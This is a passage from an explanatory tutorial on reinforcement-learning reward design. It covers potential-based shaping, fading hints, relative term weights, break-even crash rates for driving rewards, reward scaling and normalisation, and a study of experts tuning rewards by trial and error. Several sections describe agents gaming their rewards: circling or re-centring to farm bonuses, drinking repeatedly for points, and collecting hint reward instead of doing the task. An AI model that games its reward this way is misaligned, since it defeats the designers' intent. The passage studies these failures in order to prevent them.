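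The rule fixes the ranking, but it also means the robot earns 80 points in a single step for giving up. This reward may lead an agent that is still exploring to give up. For this reason, Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that their agents would die more often early in training. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over the first 500,000 steps, agents that saw a 7 × 7 patch died in 53% of episodes with this potential and 23% with no hint. Dying was never the best policy, since an episode that reached the goal collected the same total from the hint and earned the task reward as well. Deaths during training are still a problem if the agent is a real robot.

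Time limits are harder to handle. If the designer stops each episode after a fixed number of steps only to keep training manageable, the last state is not a real ending, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave its potential unchanged. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover is only about 4% of that potential. Without discounting, it would be the whole potential, and an agent could gain reward by being in a high-potential state when time ran out. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, set the potential to zero at time limits as well as at real endings. This removes the leftover, but it caused a problem in one of their experiments, described below.

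### Hints about actions, and hints that no potential can express

A potential over states can include the knowledge that short queues at a junction are good, but not that the signal should serve the east–west road when the queues form a certain pattern. Wu uses this example to introduce an extension in which the potential depends on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum still telescopes, but it now leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action, so the agent has to add the potential back to its learned values before it chooses. Suppose serving east–west is worth 20 and serving north–south 18, and the designer gives them potentials of 5 and 0. The agent will learn values of 15 and 18, and without the correction it will choose north–south.

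Some hints can't be written as a potential. Over a complete episode, a potential over states adds the same total whatever the agent does, so it can't make one kind of trip worth more than another. For example, a hint might reward a robot for every second it spends on the right-hand side of a corridor. The closest potential would reward the robot once for moving to the right and penalise it for moving back. Wu describes a car that earns +1 for centring itself in its lane and learns to leave the centre and return to it repeatedly. A potential would stop that, but the car would also earn nothing further for staying in the centre. If passengers prefer a centred car, that preference should be part of the task reward.

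Paying a milestone bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that the bonus can still change which trajectory scores best. A robot that gets 20 points the first time it reaches the lift will make a 15-second detour there even when its parcel is for the same floor. To prevent this, the designer has to record the milestone in the state, treat the 20 points as potential, and take them back when the trip ends.

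### The best behaviour stays the same, but learning may not get faster

Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers know much more about when shaping preserves the best policies than about when it makes them easier to find. Two potentials that differ only by a constant give the same best policies, but one may help an agent learn while the other may stop it from learning in a reasonable time.

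Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain this through the starting Q-values. Suppose every Q-value starts at Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action, its estimate goes up only if

task reward + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

If a good step fails this test, the agent lowers its estimate of that step's value and tries something else. In one experiment, an agent given the ideal potential, V*, on a 25 × 25 grid learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

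Shifting the potential can correct the mismatch. Adding a constant c to the potential of every state except the final ones changes the reward for each ordinary step by (γ − 1)c. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, γ = 0.95 and Q-values start at 0. A good step then looks bad unless its hint adds more than 1. Lowering the potential by 20 adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to each step, which cancels the penalty. In the Mountain Car problem, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. The shift that cancelled the step penalty worked best of those they tried.

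The drawback appears at the end of the episode, when the potential has to return to zero and the agent gets the 20 points back in one step. On one grid, Müller and Kudenko treated a timeout as the end of the episode. Some agents learned very quickly, but others got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

The size of the potential also matters. With Q-values starting at 0 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the final step earns 1 − Φ(s), so the potential has to stay below 1 or the agent will treat reaching the goal as a mistake. The potential learned from camera images had a maximum of 0.9 for this reason. The hint can also penalise progress when the potential rises very little in one step. If γ = 0.99 and the potential rises from 0.5 to 0.504, the hint is 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.5, or about −0.001, so the agent loses reward for a step in the right direction. Müller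 and Kudenko reduced this problem by using a potential that grows exponentially.

These adjustments don't explain every failure. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the path-based potential in the task with a wall and let the agent see only a 5 × 5 patch, 3 of 10 agents never learned, while all 10 learned without a hint. The potential was negative, so standing still gave a small positive reward at every step, and in the failed runs agents collected more undiscounted reward in episodes that timed out than in episodes that reached the goal. When the researchers shifted the potential so that standing still gave a negative reward, 2 of 10 agents still failed, so the positive reward does not seem to be the only cause.

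The learning algorithm also affects how much a potential can help. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that PPO usually evaluates an action by the rewards over many following steps, and over that many steps most of the hint cancels out. The telescoping that keeps the best policy unchanged can therefore also remove the guidance. The lava results show that PPO can still benefit. One likely reason is that PPO relies partly on its estimates of how good each state is, and early in training these do not yet account for the potential.

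Training methods that rescale the reward weaken the guarantee. *TACO* (2026) trains language models to use tools by combining a potential-style signal with GRPO, a method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Partly because GRPO rescales the reward, the paper treats the theorem as an argument for the form of the signal rather than as a guarantee for the whole system.

### Fading a hint out

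A designer whose hint doesn't fit a potential can give it a weight β and reduce β to zero during training, so that the reward at each stage is

task reward + β × hint

When a hint is faded out, the last part of training uses the task reward alone. Knox lists fading among the recognized safe methods of shaping, but none of the eight driving rewards with shaping that he examined closely used any of them. Fading works with any kind of hint, including rewards for keeping right or for choosing a particular action.

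In Klassen's example, a move forward and a move back together earn 3β − 2, so circling loses reward once β falls below 2/3, well before the hint disappears. But an agent that has spent the first half of training circling may be slow to try anything else, especially if it explores less over time. If the task reward is sparse, the agent may also have no other signal to learn from as the hint fades. A potential keeps the best policy the same throughout training, whereas fading restores it only late and requires the designer to choose how fast to fade the hint. An outer algorithm can learn the hint's weight instead of following a fixed schedule.

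Designers can also fade a potential by lowering its multiplier β. If β changes only between episodes, the middle terms of the hint still cancel within each episode, so the ranking of policies never changes. If β changes during an episode, the designer has to multiply each potential by the β that applies when the agent is in that state, so that the middle terms still cancel. Algorithms that learn from stored experience also need to update the stored rewards, which include the old hint. Müller and Kudenko's image-based system recalculates them each time the potential changes.

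Knox recommends that designers, whichever method they use, plot the return with the hint and the return without it during training. If the return with the hint rises while the other stays flat, the agent is probably collecting the hint's reward instead of doing the task.

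## How large should one term be relative to another?

The designer has to decide how much each term counts, because a term can change which behaviour is best. The exception is a hint written as a potential, which can't change the best behaviour however large it is.

The delivery robot again gets +100 for a delivery, −1 for each second and −c for a collision, but now has two new routes. The safe route takes 60 seconds. The fast route takes 40, but on one trip in ten the robot hits something and still delivers. The safe route's return is 100 − 60 = 40, and the fast route's average return is 100 − 40 − 0.1c = 60 − 0.1c, so the two are equal when c = 200.

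The designer therefore only needs to judge whether preventing one collision is worth 200 seconds of delay, not find an exact value for c. If a typical collision takes up ten minutes of staff time, c should be about 600. The fast route would then be worth taking only if it led to a collision on fewer than one trip in 30.

This calculation works only if the designer can predict how each policy will turn out. Designers usually can't do this before training, so they use rules of thumb about size instead.

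### Bringing terms into comparable ranges

One rule is to scale every measurement before weighting it, so that typical values fall in a similar range, often 0 to 1. Otherwise the weights are hard to interpret. *HLO-AMP* (2026), which trains robots to walk and handle objects, uses weights that run from 10 for the main task reward down to −0.0005 for squared joint torques. If 12 joints each exert 20 newton-metres, their squared torques add up to 4,800, so even that small weight produces a penalty of 2.4, about half of the 5-point bonus the robot earns at each step for keeping the episode going.

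*SSR* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, divides each joint's speed by its maximum, squares the result and averages over the joints. Its weights for terms such as speed, posture and smooth movement lie between 0.12 and 1 in absolute value. In *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019), Traue, Book and colleagues divide every quantity, such as current or torque, by its safety limit and recommend weights that sum to 1, so that each weight is a share of the total.

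Scaling makes the terms' values comparable, but it doesn't determine how important each term is. It also depends on which values count as typical. A joint moving at a tenth of its maximum speed adds only 0.01 to the squared measurement, so a weight of −0.96 will have little effect on a robot that always moves slowly.

Typical values also change as the agent learns. A snake-like robot learning to swim moves forward slowly at first, so it gets little reward for speed but is penalised for every joint movement. If the penalties outweigh the speed reward at this stage, the robot learns to stay still. Kimoto and colleagues therefore set the weights for joint speed and mechanical work at only −0.002 and −0.005, against 10 for forward speed. They also lowered the weight on forward speed gradually, because too large a value favoured fast swimming in thin fluids at the expense of swimming in thick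 ones.

### Comparing totals instead of single steps

An agent maximizes its return, so a term's influence depends on its total over a trajectory. Suppose the delivery robot makes one decision a second, and an engineer raises this to ten without changing the −1 per step. A 60-second trip now loses 600 points instead of 60, so the robot gets a higher return by giving up than by delivering. A collision penalty of 200 now equals the penalty for 20 seconds of delay instead of 200.

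*Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) trains a robot with legs and wheels and avoids this problem by multiplying every term by the step length, 0.02 seconds. The weights are then in points per second. A fall happens only once, so its penalty shouldn't shrink when the steps get shorter. The fall term is therefore 1 divided by the step length, which cancels the multiplication, so a fall subtracts 4 points at any step length.

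The same distinction applies to bonuses. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained a simulated human arm with 26 muscles for tasks such as pressing buttons and following a moving target with a finger. In the button task, the agent earned a bonus once for each correct press, and a bonus weight of 8 worked well. In the tracking task, it earned the bonus at every step that the finger spent inside the target, and a weight of 8 gave worse tracking than weights of 1 or less. At 20 steps a second, a finger that stays inside the target for the full ten seconds collects the bonus 200 times, and the researchers suspect that the larger total caused the worse tracking.

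Totals are harder to compare when trajectories vary in length. A time penalty that is small compared with the delivery reward on a short trip can outweigh it on a trip across the hospital site. Discounting limits the total from repeated rewards. With γ = 0.99, one point at every step adds up to a discounted total of at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, even if the task never ends.

### Rewards and penalties that end an episode

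An agent that loses points at every step can score higher by ending the episode early, even by failing. Designers therefore try to make the penalty for failure larger than the most the agent could lose from the other terms if the episode continued.

Traue and colleagues give an exact rule for motors. Their toolbox stops an episode when a motor exceeds a safety limit. If the reward at each step is never below −1, the worst possible future is −1 at every step forever, which has a discounted total of

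−1 − γ − γ² − … = −1/(1 − γ)

They use this number as the penalty, which is −100 when γ = 0.99. If the penalty were only −10, an agent that expected to lose 0.5 points at every step would expect a return of −50 from continuing, so it would do better by breaking the limit immediately. A designer can also add a constant so that every reward is zero or more. Breaking a limit then needs no penalty, because ending the episode can't earn the agent more than continuing. *HLO-AMP*'s bonus for keeping the episode going has a similar purpose.

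Removing the incentive to fail doesn't always stop failures. In one test with positive rewards, ten agents broke the motor's limits about as often at the end of training as at the start. Traue and colleagues suggest that the best control keeps the current close to its limit, so the random noise that training adds to actions can easily push it over.

Similarly, the reward for success should exceed the total penalties incurred in achieving it. The delivery robot's trips can last 300 seconds, so a delivery reward above 300 would make any collision-free delivery better than giving up at once. A much larger reward would weaken every penalty that the agent can incur on the way to success. For example, if the reward for a delivery is 10,000 and the penalty for a collision is 200, a robot on a 60-second trip should accept as many as 49 collisions rather than fail to deliver.

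Very large penalties can also disrupt learning. Kimoto and colleagues subtract 10,000 when their simulation breaks down, although a trained robot's return averages only about 170. That may be reasonable for a fault that no useful behaviour should cause, but most penalties involve a trade-off. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) sets the reward to zero whenever the penalties exceed the rewards, to keep training stable. But once a step's reward has reached zero, a harder collision lowers it no further than a light one.

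### Putting everything in money

If all the terms are in the same unit, the designer can add them without choosing weights. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the unit for driving. The return would be the change in expected net profit for everyone a trip affects, including passengers, other road users and the company that runs the car.

Suppose the hospital values a minute's delay at 50 cents, and a typical collision costs $100 in repairs and staff time. The fast route saves 20 seconds, worth about 17 cents, but adds an average of $10 in collision costs, so the robot should take the safe route. In the earlier units, c would be 12,000 seconds.

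Governments already put a dollar value on some outcomes that seem impossible to price. For example, they use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's value for 2020 was $11.6 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death was worth $11.60. A designer can use the $11.6 million figure as a starting point for the cost of a serious crash, although it is now out of date.

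Other outcomes are harder to convert. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking traffic laws include fines, time in court and even prison, but leave out costs to other people. Passenger comfort is difficult to define, let alone price. A business with a clear financial objective may also have limits that aren't financial. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Optimization*, Seurin and Shirvan (2023) trained agents to arrange the fuel in a reactor, using a single score that combines fuel costs with safety and operating limits. They call the shape of this score a "fudge factor" that affects how stably the agents learn.

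### Checking that clear cases come out in the right order

A designer can test the chosen weights without training an agent. Knox and colleagues propose finding two trajectories that almost everyone would rank the same way and checking that the better one has the higher return under those weights.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. On a 10 km trip that earns 10 points per kilometre, staying parked returns 0. If a crash subtracts 30 points, driving halfway and crashing returns 50 − 30 = 20, so the reward ranks the crash above staying parked. The penalty must be more than 50 points for staying parked to rank higher.

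Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. Of the ten they examined closely, nine contained enough information to compare the return for crashing halfway through a drive with the return for staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for crashing. The crash penalties were low partly because the designers wanted their agents to keep driving and learning. Hints, which most of the papers used, can also add reward to a drive that ends in a crash.

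Failing a comparison shows that something is wrong with the reward, but passing just one shows very little. Muslimani and colleagues score the reward over many pairs. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs that the reward and a person rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total number of pairs. With 12 agreements and 3 disagreements, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

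In their Lunar Lander study, all 11 practitioners could see the returns of 15 pairs of landings and which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Six of them also saw this score whenever they changed a weight. Agents trained on those six practitioners' final weights reached the pad in 63% of test landings, against 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with so few people the size of the benefit is uncertain.

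### Finding the crash rate at which driving breaks even

The two driving rewards that passed the ranking test could still have been dangerous, because real driving involves a chance of crashing rather than a choice to crash. Knox and colleagues therefore use a second test, based on an old idea from utility theory. Choose a safe option that the agent can always take, such as staying parked, and a gamble that ends in either success or failure. Then find the probability of success p at which the gamble and the safe option have the same expected return:

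G(safe) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(failure)

Here G is the return of a trajectory, and p is the indifference point. Suppose a crash on the 10 km trip costs 100 points. Staying parked returns 0, a successful trip returns 100, and a crash halfway returns 50 − 100 = −50. The equation becomes

0 = 100p − 50(1 − p)

so p = 1/3. Under this reward, a car that completes only 40% of its trips and crashes on the rest should still drive.

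Crashes per kilometre are easier to judge than p. At p = 1/3 there are two crashes for every successful trip. The successful trip covers 10 km and the two crashed trips cover 5 km each, so there are two crashes in 20 km, or one every 10 km. In this example, dividing the crash penalty of 100 by the 10 points earned per kilometre gives the same figure, because the penalty cancels the reward for 10 km of driving.

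| Crash penalty | Return for crashing halfway | Indifference point p | Break-even crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | None, since even crashing beats parking | – |
| 100 | −50 | 0.33 | One per 10 km |
| 10,000 | −9,950 | 0.99 | One per 1,000 km |
| 10,000,000 | −9,999,950 | 0.99999 | One per 1,000,000 km |

The designer can then compare the break-even rate with a crash rate that people accept. Knox and colleagues used police-reported collisions in the United States. As a very low standard, they took the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most collisions per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. Under all nine reward functions, a car that crashed more often than this would still score higher by driving than by parking. Even under the strictest of the nine, this would be true of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often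 as the drunk teenagers.

One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all of the papers used discounting in training. The papers describe research projects, mostly in simulation, so the survey doesn't show how companies train the cars now on the road. Still, a factor of 2,000 is far too large to be explained by a rough estimate of drunk driving.

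The test works for other tasks that have a safe default. In a video game, for example, the safe option might be to finish the level now, and the gamble might be to look for more points and risk running out of time.

### Learning with a very large penalty

A penalty of 10 million expresses the right preference but is hard to learn from. An agent that crashes on one trip in a thousand would average about −9,900 points a trip, while a parked car gets 0. Driving scores better than staying parked only if the agent crashes on fewer than about one trip in 100,000. An agent that starts by crashing often will probably learn to stay parked, and so stop getting practice at driving.

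Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't think it justifies a low penalty. They point out that the penalty that keeps an agent both driving and careful depends on how well it currently drives. In the 10 km example, if the agent crashes on one trip in ten, driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as the crash penalty is below 950. If it crashes on one trip in a thousand, the penalty can be as high as 99,950. They suggest choosing the true penalty at the start, training with a much smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the agent improves, so that, as with a hint that fades out, the agent finishes training on the reward the designer wanted.

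They don't test this schedule, and training could be difficult in its last stages. An agent that crashes once in a million kilometres rarely receives the penalty, so it needs a huge amount of simulated driving to learn whether a change has made it safer. Some designers set a limit on the crash rate instead of penalizing each crash.

Knox and colleagues also suggest starting with a policy that is already good, and a robot experiment in *Trajectory First* (2025) gives this some support. The paper describes a common problem with collision penalties: a robot learns to move unsafely if the penalty is too low and avoids touching anything if it is too high. The researchers greatly increased the penalty in a button-pressing task. Robots trained with an existing method stopped interacting with the button, and their returns were close to zero. When training began from good trajectories found in an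 earlier phase, every policy pressed the button, although returns were lower than with the normal penalty.

### How precise do the weights have to be?

The delivery robot takes the fast route whether the penalty for a collision is 10 points or 190, because the best policy changes only at the break-even penalty of 200. A small change in a weight that crosses a break-even value can therefore affect the robot's behavior more than a large change that doesn't.

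The simulated arm shows both patterns. Selder and colleagues trained more than 500 policies with a reward whose three terms were a penalty for distance between finger and target, a bonus for completing the task, and a penalty for effort. They found that in the button task, without the effort penalty, changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 made hardly any difference. They call this range three orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 100. Bonus weights from 0.5 to 100 all gave 100% success, but the larger ones slowed learning. Training took 12 million steps with a weight of 8 and 24 million with a weight of 100.

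The ratio of these two terms can vary widely with little effect on which policy is best, because an arm that moves to the button and presses it does well on both. Each term must still be large enough for the agent to learn from. With a bonus weight of 0.25, agents typically reached the buttons but failed to press them.

The effort term works against the distance and bonus terms because it penalizes every movement but barely penalizes keeping still. Selder and colleagues tried effort weights from 0.05 to 20, with the distance weight at 1 and the bonus at 8. Success tended to fall once the effort weight reached about 2, depending on how they measured effort. With three of the four measures, the agent either failed completely or could press only the nearest button when the weight was above 10. The fourth measure, the sum of the squared muscle commands, worked over the widest range of weights.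 They advise leaving effort out at first and adding it only if the arm trembles or moves erratically.

They conclude that designers don't need to find one exact set of weights. That seems right for terms that agree with each other, but the effort results show designers can't assume it for terms that conflict.

Some conflicting terms also work across a range of relative weights. In *Learning Dynamic Neural Evidence Representations for Time-Adaptive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide when a system has recorded enough brain activity to identify a user's command. Waiting makes the answer more accurate but slower. The agent receives a reward for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one and a small penalty for each extra quarter of a second.

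Cao and colleagues tried five values of each of the three weights, or 125 combinations. At one extreme, the agent should wait another quarter of a second if that would raise its chance of being right by more than 0.5 percentage points; at the other, the gain has to be more than 12.5 points. Yet the system's information rate varied only from 129.56 to 135.99 bits a minute, about 5%. Each result was averaged over the five values of one weight, so individual combinations may have differed more. The variation is probably also small because the measure counts both speed and accuracy, so a gain in one can partly make up for a loss in the other.

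A designer can't count on such a wide margin. In the Lunar Lander study, a small fuel penalty may have been enough to ruin one participant's agents. The best weight can also depend on settings unrelated to the designer's goals. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) adjusts the movements of an already trained robot so that it follows a requested route while still completing its task. The method involves the same kind of weighted sum, although it isn't reinforcement learning. The sum gave its best results only when the weight was close to 1, and even that depended on the step size, which is the size of each adjustment. A weight of 1 was best at a step size of 8, but its success rate fell to 55.6% at a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 still worked at 32 but performed worse at small step sizes.

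At large weights the robot stopped following the requested route but still completed its task as often as it had before the adjustments. The problem showed up only in a separate measure of how well the robot followed the route.

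## What goes wrong when weights are tuned by trial and error?

Calculating break-even points takes work, and most designers tune weights by trial and error instead. They choose weights, train an agent, watch what it does, change a weight and train again. Some now have a language model run this loop.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had written a reward function in the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had used trial and error on their latest one, as had the designers of all the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed. To judge a reward, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance metric. Only two scored example trajectories, which is the one check of the three that doesn't require training an agent.

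Seven of the practitioners corrected which behavior they rewarded after seeing the agent exploit a loophole, and thirteen changed the reward to help the agent learn when progress stalled. Both kinds of change usually go into the same set of weights, so nobody can tell afterwards which weights describe the task and which only suit the learning algorithm.

### Why the scale of a reward matters to a learner

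Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can determine whether a learning algorithm finds that policy in practice.

Tuning the weights can change the size of each learning step. Many algorithms change the policy by an amount proportional to the advantage, which is how much better an action did than a baseline. If the designer multiplies the reward by 100, the advantages and the policy changes also become 100 times larger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that very large advantages can make updates too aggressive and very small advantages can make updates vanish.

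Scale also affects the neural network that estimates future returns. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed that under the simplest training method, doubling the returns quadruples the updates to the network's lower layers. Those updates are proportional to the prediction error times the last layer's weights, and both double. A reward 100 times larger therefore makes the updates 10,000 times larger. Adam is a popular training method that adjusts each update according to the size of recent ones. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), it seems to cancel much of this effect in agents that make a single value estimate.

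Changing the discount factor can have the same effect as rescaling the reward. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the discounted total from a steady reward up to ten times as large, so the network has to predict much larger numbers even though no reward weight has changed.

The scale of the rewards can also affect exploration. Many algorithms add a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably, often 0.01 times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of the agent's choices. An agent that picks evenly among three actions has an entropy of about 1.1, so its bonus is 0.011 per step. That is small next to a reward of 1, but it is 11 times as large as a reward of 0.001, and the agent may then do best by acting at random. Algorithms that explore by taking an occasional random action don't have this problem.

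In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) used Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a ball, to test the effect of reward scale. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play. A2C, a common algorithm, scored 0.002 when rewards were 1,000 times their normal size and also scored close to zero when they were a thousandth of it. Luo doesn't give a cause for the second failure, but A2C had an entropy bonus with the usual 0.01 multiplier, which may have outweighed the reward.

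The same change to a reward can affect learning algorithms differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents learned to adjust the settings of an optimization program. Dividing the reward by the problem size greatly helped agents trained with DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, but barely helped those trained with PPO, which did badly either way.

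### What normalisation can and can't fix

An early remedy was to clip rewards. DQN, a program that learned many Atari games with the same settings, treated every reward above 1 as 1 and every reward below −1 as −1. Clipping limits the size of the rewards but changes the objective. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but after clipping both are worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer ghosts.

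Van Hasselt and colleagues' alternative, PopArt, rescales the returns that the network learns to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of those returns and trains the network to output (return − μ)/σ. Multiplying the output by σ and adding μ gives the prediction in points. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that every prediction in points stays the same. Suppose μ = 50, σ = 10 and the output is 0.5, so the prediction is 55 points. If μ rises to 60 and σ to 20, the adjusted output is −0.25, and the prediction is still 60 − 5 = 55 points.

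With PopArt in place of clipping, agents learned to hunt ghosts. PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games, but the median improvement was only 0.4%. In Time Pilot, the agent trained on the true scores went straight for a mothership to reach the next level, while the agent trained on clipped rewards shot at everything and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to planning about a dozen seconds ahead. With such a short horizon, training on the true scores worked less well, even though they were the right weights.

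PopArt raised A2C's score on Catch from 0.002 to 0.996 when Luo multiplied the rewards by 1,000, but it didn't help when the rewards were a thousandth of their normal size. Other results also depend on the learner and the task:

- *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that scaling rewards helped a simple algorithm when its value network got 1 or 10 updates per round, but had no significant effect when it got 100.
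- In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing reward scaling cut the average score on one pole-balancing task from 848 to 715, though with only three runs the second figure is very uncertain. On an easier version of the task the score stayed at 999.
- *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) found that normalising throughout training hurt agents in Craftax-Classic, a survival game, and made little difference in tasks with continuous movement.

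Normalising the whole return can't correct a bad ratio between two terms. If the delivery robot's designer sets the penalty for a collision equal to the penalty for 20 seconds of delay, the two are still equal after normalisation divides both by σ.

Normalising each term separately changes the ratios between terms, and can keep changing them during training. Suppose trips vary by 10 seconds (one standard deviation) and collisions by 0.5 per trip, and the designer divides each term by its own figure. One collision then counts as much as 10/0.5 = 20 seconds. If the robot improves until collisions vary by only 0.1 per trip, one collision counts as much as 100 seconds, although the designer hasn't changed the weights. Subtracting the average reward at each step is also risky, because it shifts the reward by a constant, which can change the best policy when trajectories differ in length. PPO's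 usual method avoids this by dividing the rewards without subtracting anything.

### Does a reward that suits one learner suit another?

Booth and colleagues tested this on Hungry Thirsty, a grid that Singh and colleagues had used in their search for an optimal reward function. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. In Booth and colleagues' tests, an episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function is four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

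| State | Position in the list | Task metric | One expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | a | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | b | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed and thirsty | c | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | d | 1 | 1.0 |

The researchers trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 reward functions, under several discount factors and learning rates. They ranked the functions by the total number of steps the agents spent fed during training, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0.

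Kendall's tau was between 0.04 and 0.12 in every comparison. Even at 0.12, two rankings agree on only 56% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. For example, agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps fed when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because ten agents give only a rough estimate and many of the functions may have performed about equally. The measure also counts progress during training, so a reward function gets a low rank if agents learn the right behaviour from it slowly.

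One reward function, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], did well at all three discount factors. It was the best at γ = 0.99, and in a retest with 1,000 trials it did about as well as the function that had seemed best at γ = 0.5 and better than the one that had seemed best at γ = 0.8. It is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. Every episode has 200 steps, so neither change affects which policy is best. But another function clearly beat it at a higher learning rate, so even a reward function that describes the task accurately may need rescaling for a new learner.

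Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by experts. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the rankings of these functions barely correlated, with a tau between −0.08 and 0.13. The rankings for PPO and A2C correlated slightly more, at 0.25, and the best reward function for both was the task metric itself.

These results cast doubt on many comparisons between algorithms. If a researcher tunes a reward with one algorithm and then tests a second algorithm on the same reward, the second may perform worse only because the reward doesn't suit it.

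### Why did experts write rewards that failed?

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. All had done research in reinforcement learning or taken an in-depth course on it. They could see the task metric plotted during training and watch the trained agent. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average. All but one added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

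The researchers checked each submitted reward by calculating its best policy and comparing it with the best policy for the task metric. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) gave a policy that did equally well on the metric. Only 14 did when the food and water were in opposite corners, so the other 16 (53%) failed to describe the task in at least one layout.

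The last column of the table above shows a reward function that failed. The expert explained it by ranking the states: being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being only hungry is better than being only thirsty. The reward function failed, even though these rankings seem sensible, because the agent maximizes the sum of the rewards and can collect 0.3 repeatedly by standing at the water and drinking.

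A rough calculation shows why it stays there. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, and thirst returns after ten steps, the average. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food and 1 for one step of eating, then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The trip returns −5.3 over 19 steps. Staying at the water for 19 steps earns up to 5.7, or somewhat less if thirst returns between drinks. The trip is still better under the task metric, where it earns 1 and staying earns 0.

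If the food is only three steps away, the agent earns 0.9 on the way there and 7 for eating, then loses 3 on the way back, for a total of 4.9 over 13 steps. Staying earns at most 3.9, so the agent should now go and eat. A designer who tested this reward only on the easy layout could conclude that it was correct.

Most of the experts (83%) rated states in this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One expert who did mention it warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, but still gave that state 0.5. The resulting reward function failed when the food and water were far apart.

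The researchers also looked for overfitting, meaning the choice of a reward that suits one learner at the expense of others. They counted a reward as overfitted if an earlier attempt by the same expert did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Of the 22 experts, 15 overfitted. One had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 138,000 fed steps with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave about 1,000. The submitted numbers are much larger and also have different ratios, so scale may be only part of the explanation.

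This measure easily counts an expert as overfitting, since an earlier reward only has to beat the submitted one with any one of three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 experts overfitted. Neither measure shows whether the submitted reward was better with the algorithm and settings that the expert had chosen. The results therefore show that many experts passed over rewards that worked better in other setups, but they don't establish that the experts did so because they had tuned too closely to their own learner.

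The study was also limited to one small task, gave participants only an hour, and recruited mostly students. It had no comparison group that designed rewards in another way, so it can't show how much of the failure came from trial and error. People who rate states one at a time could make the same mistake on their first attempt.

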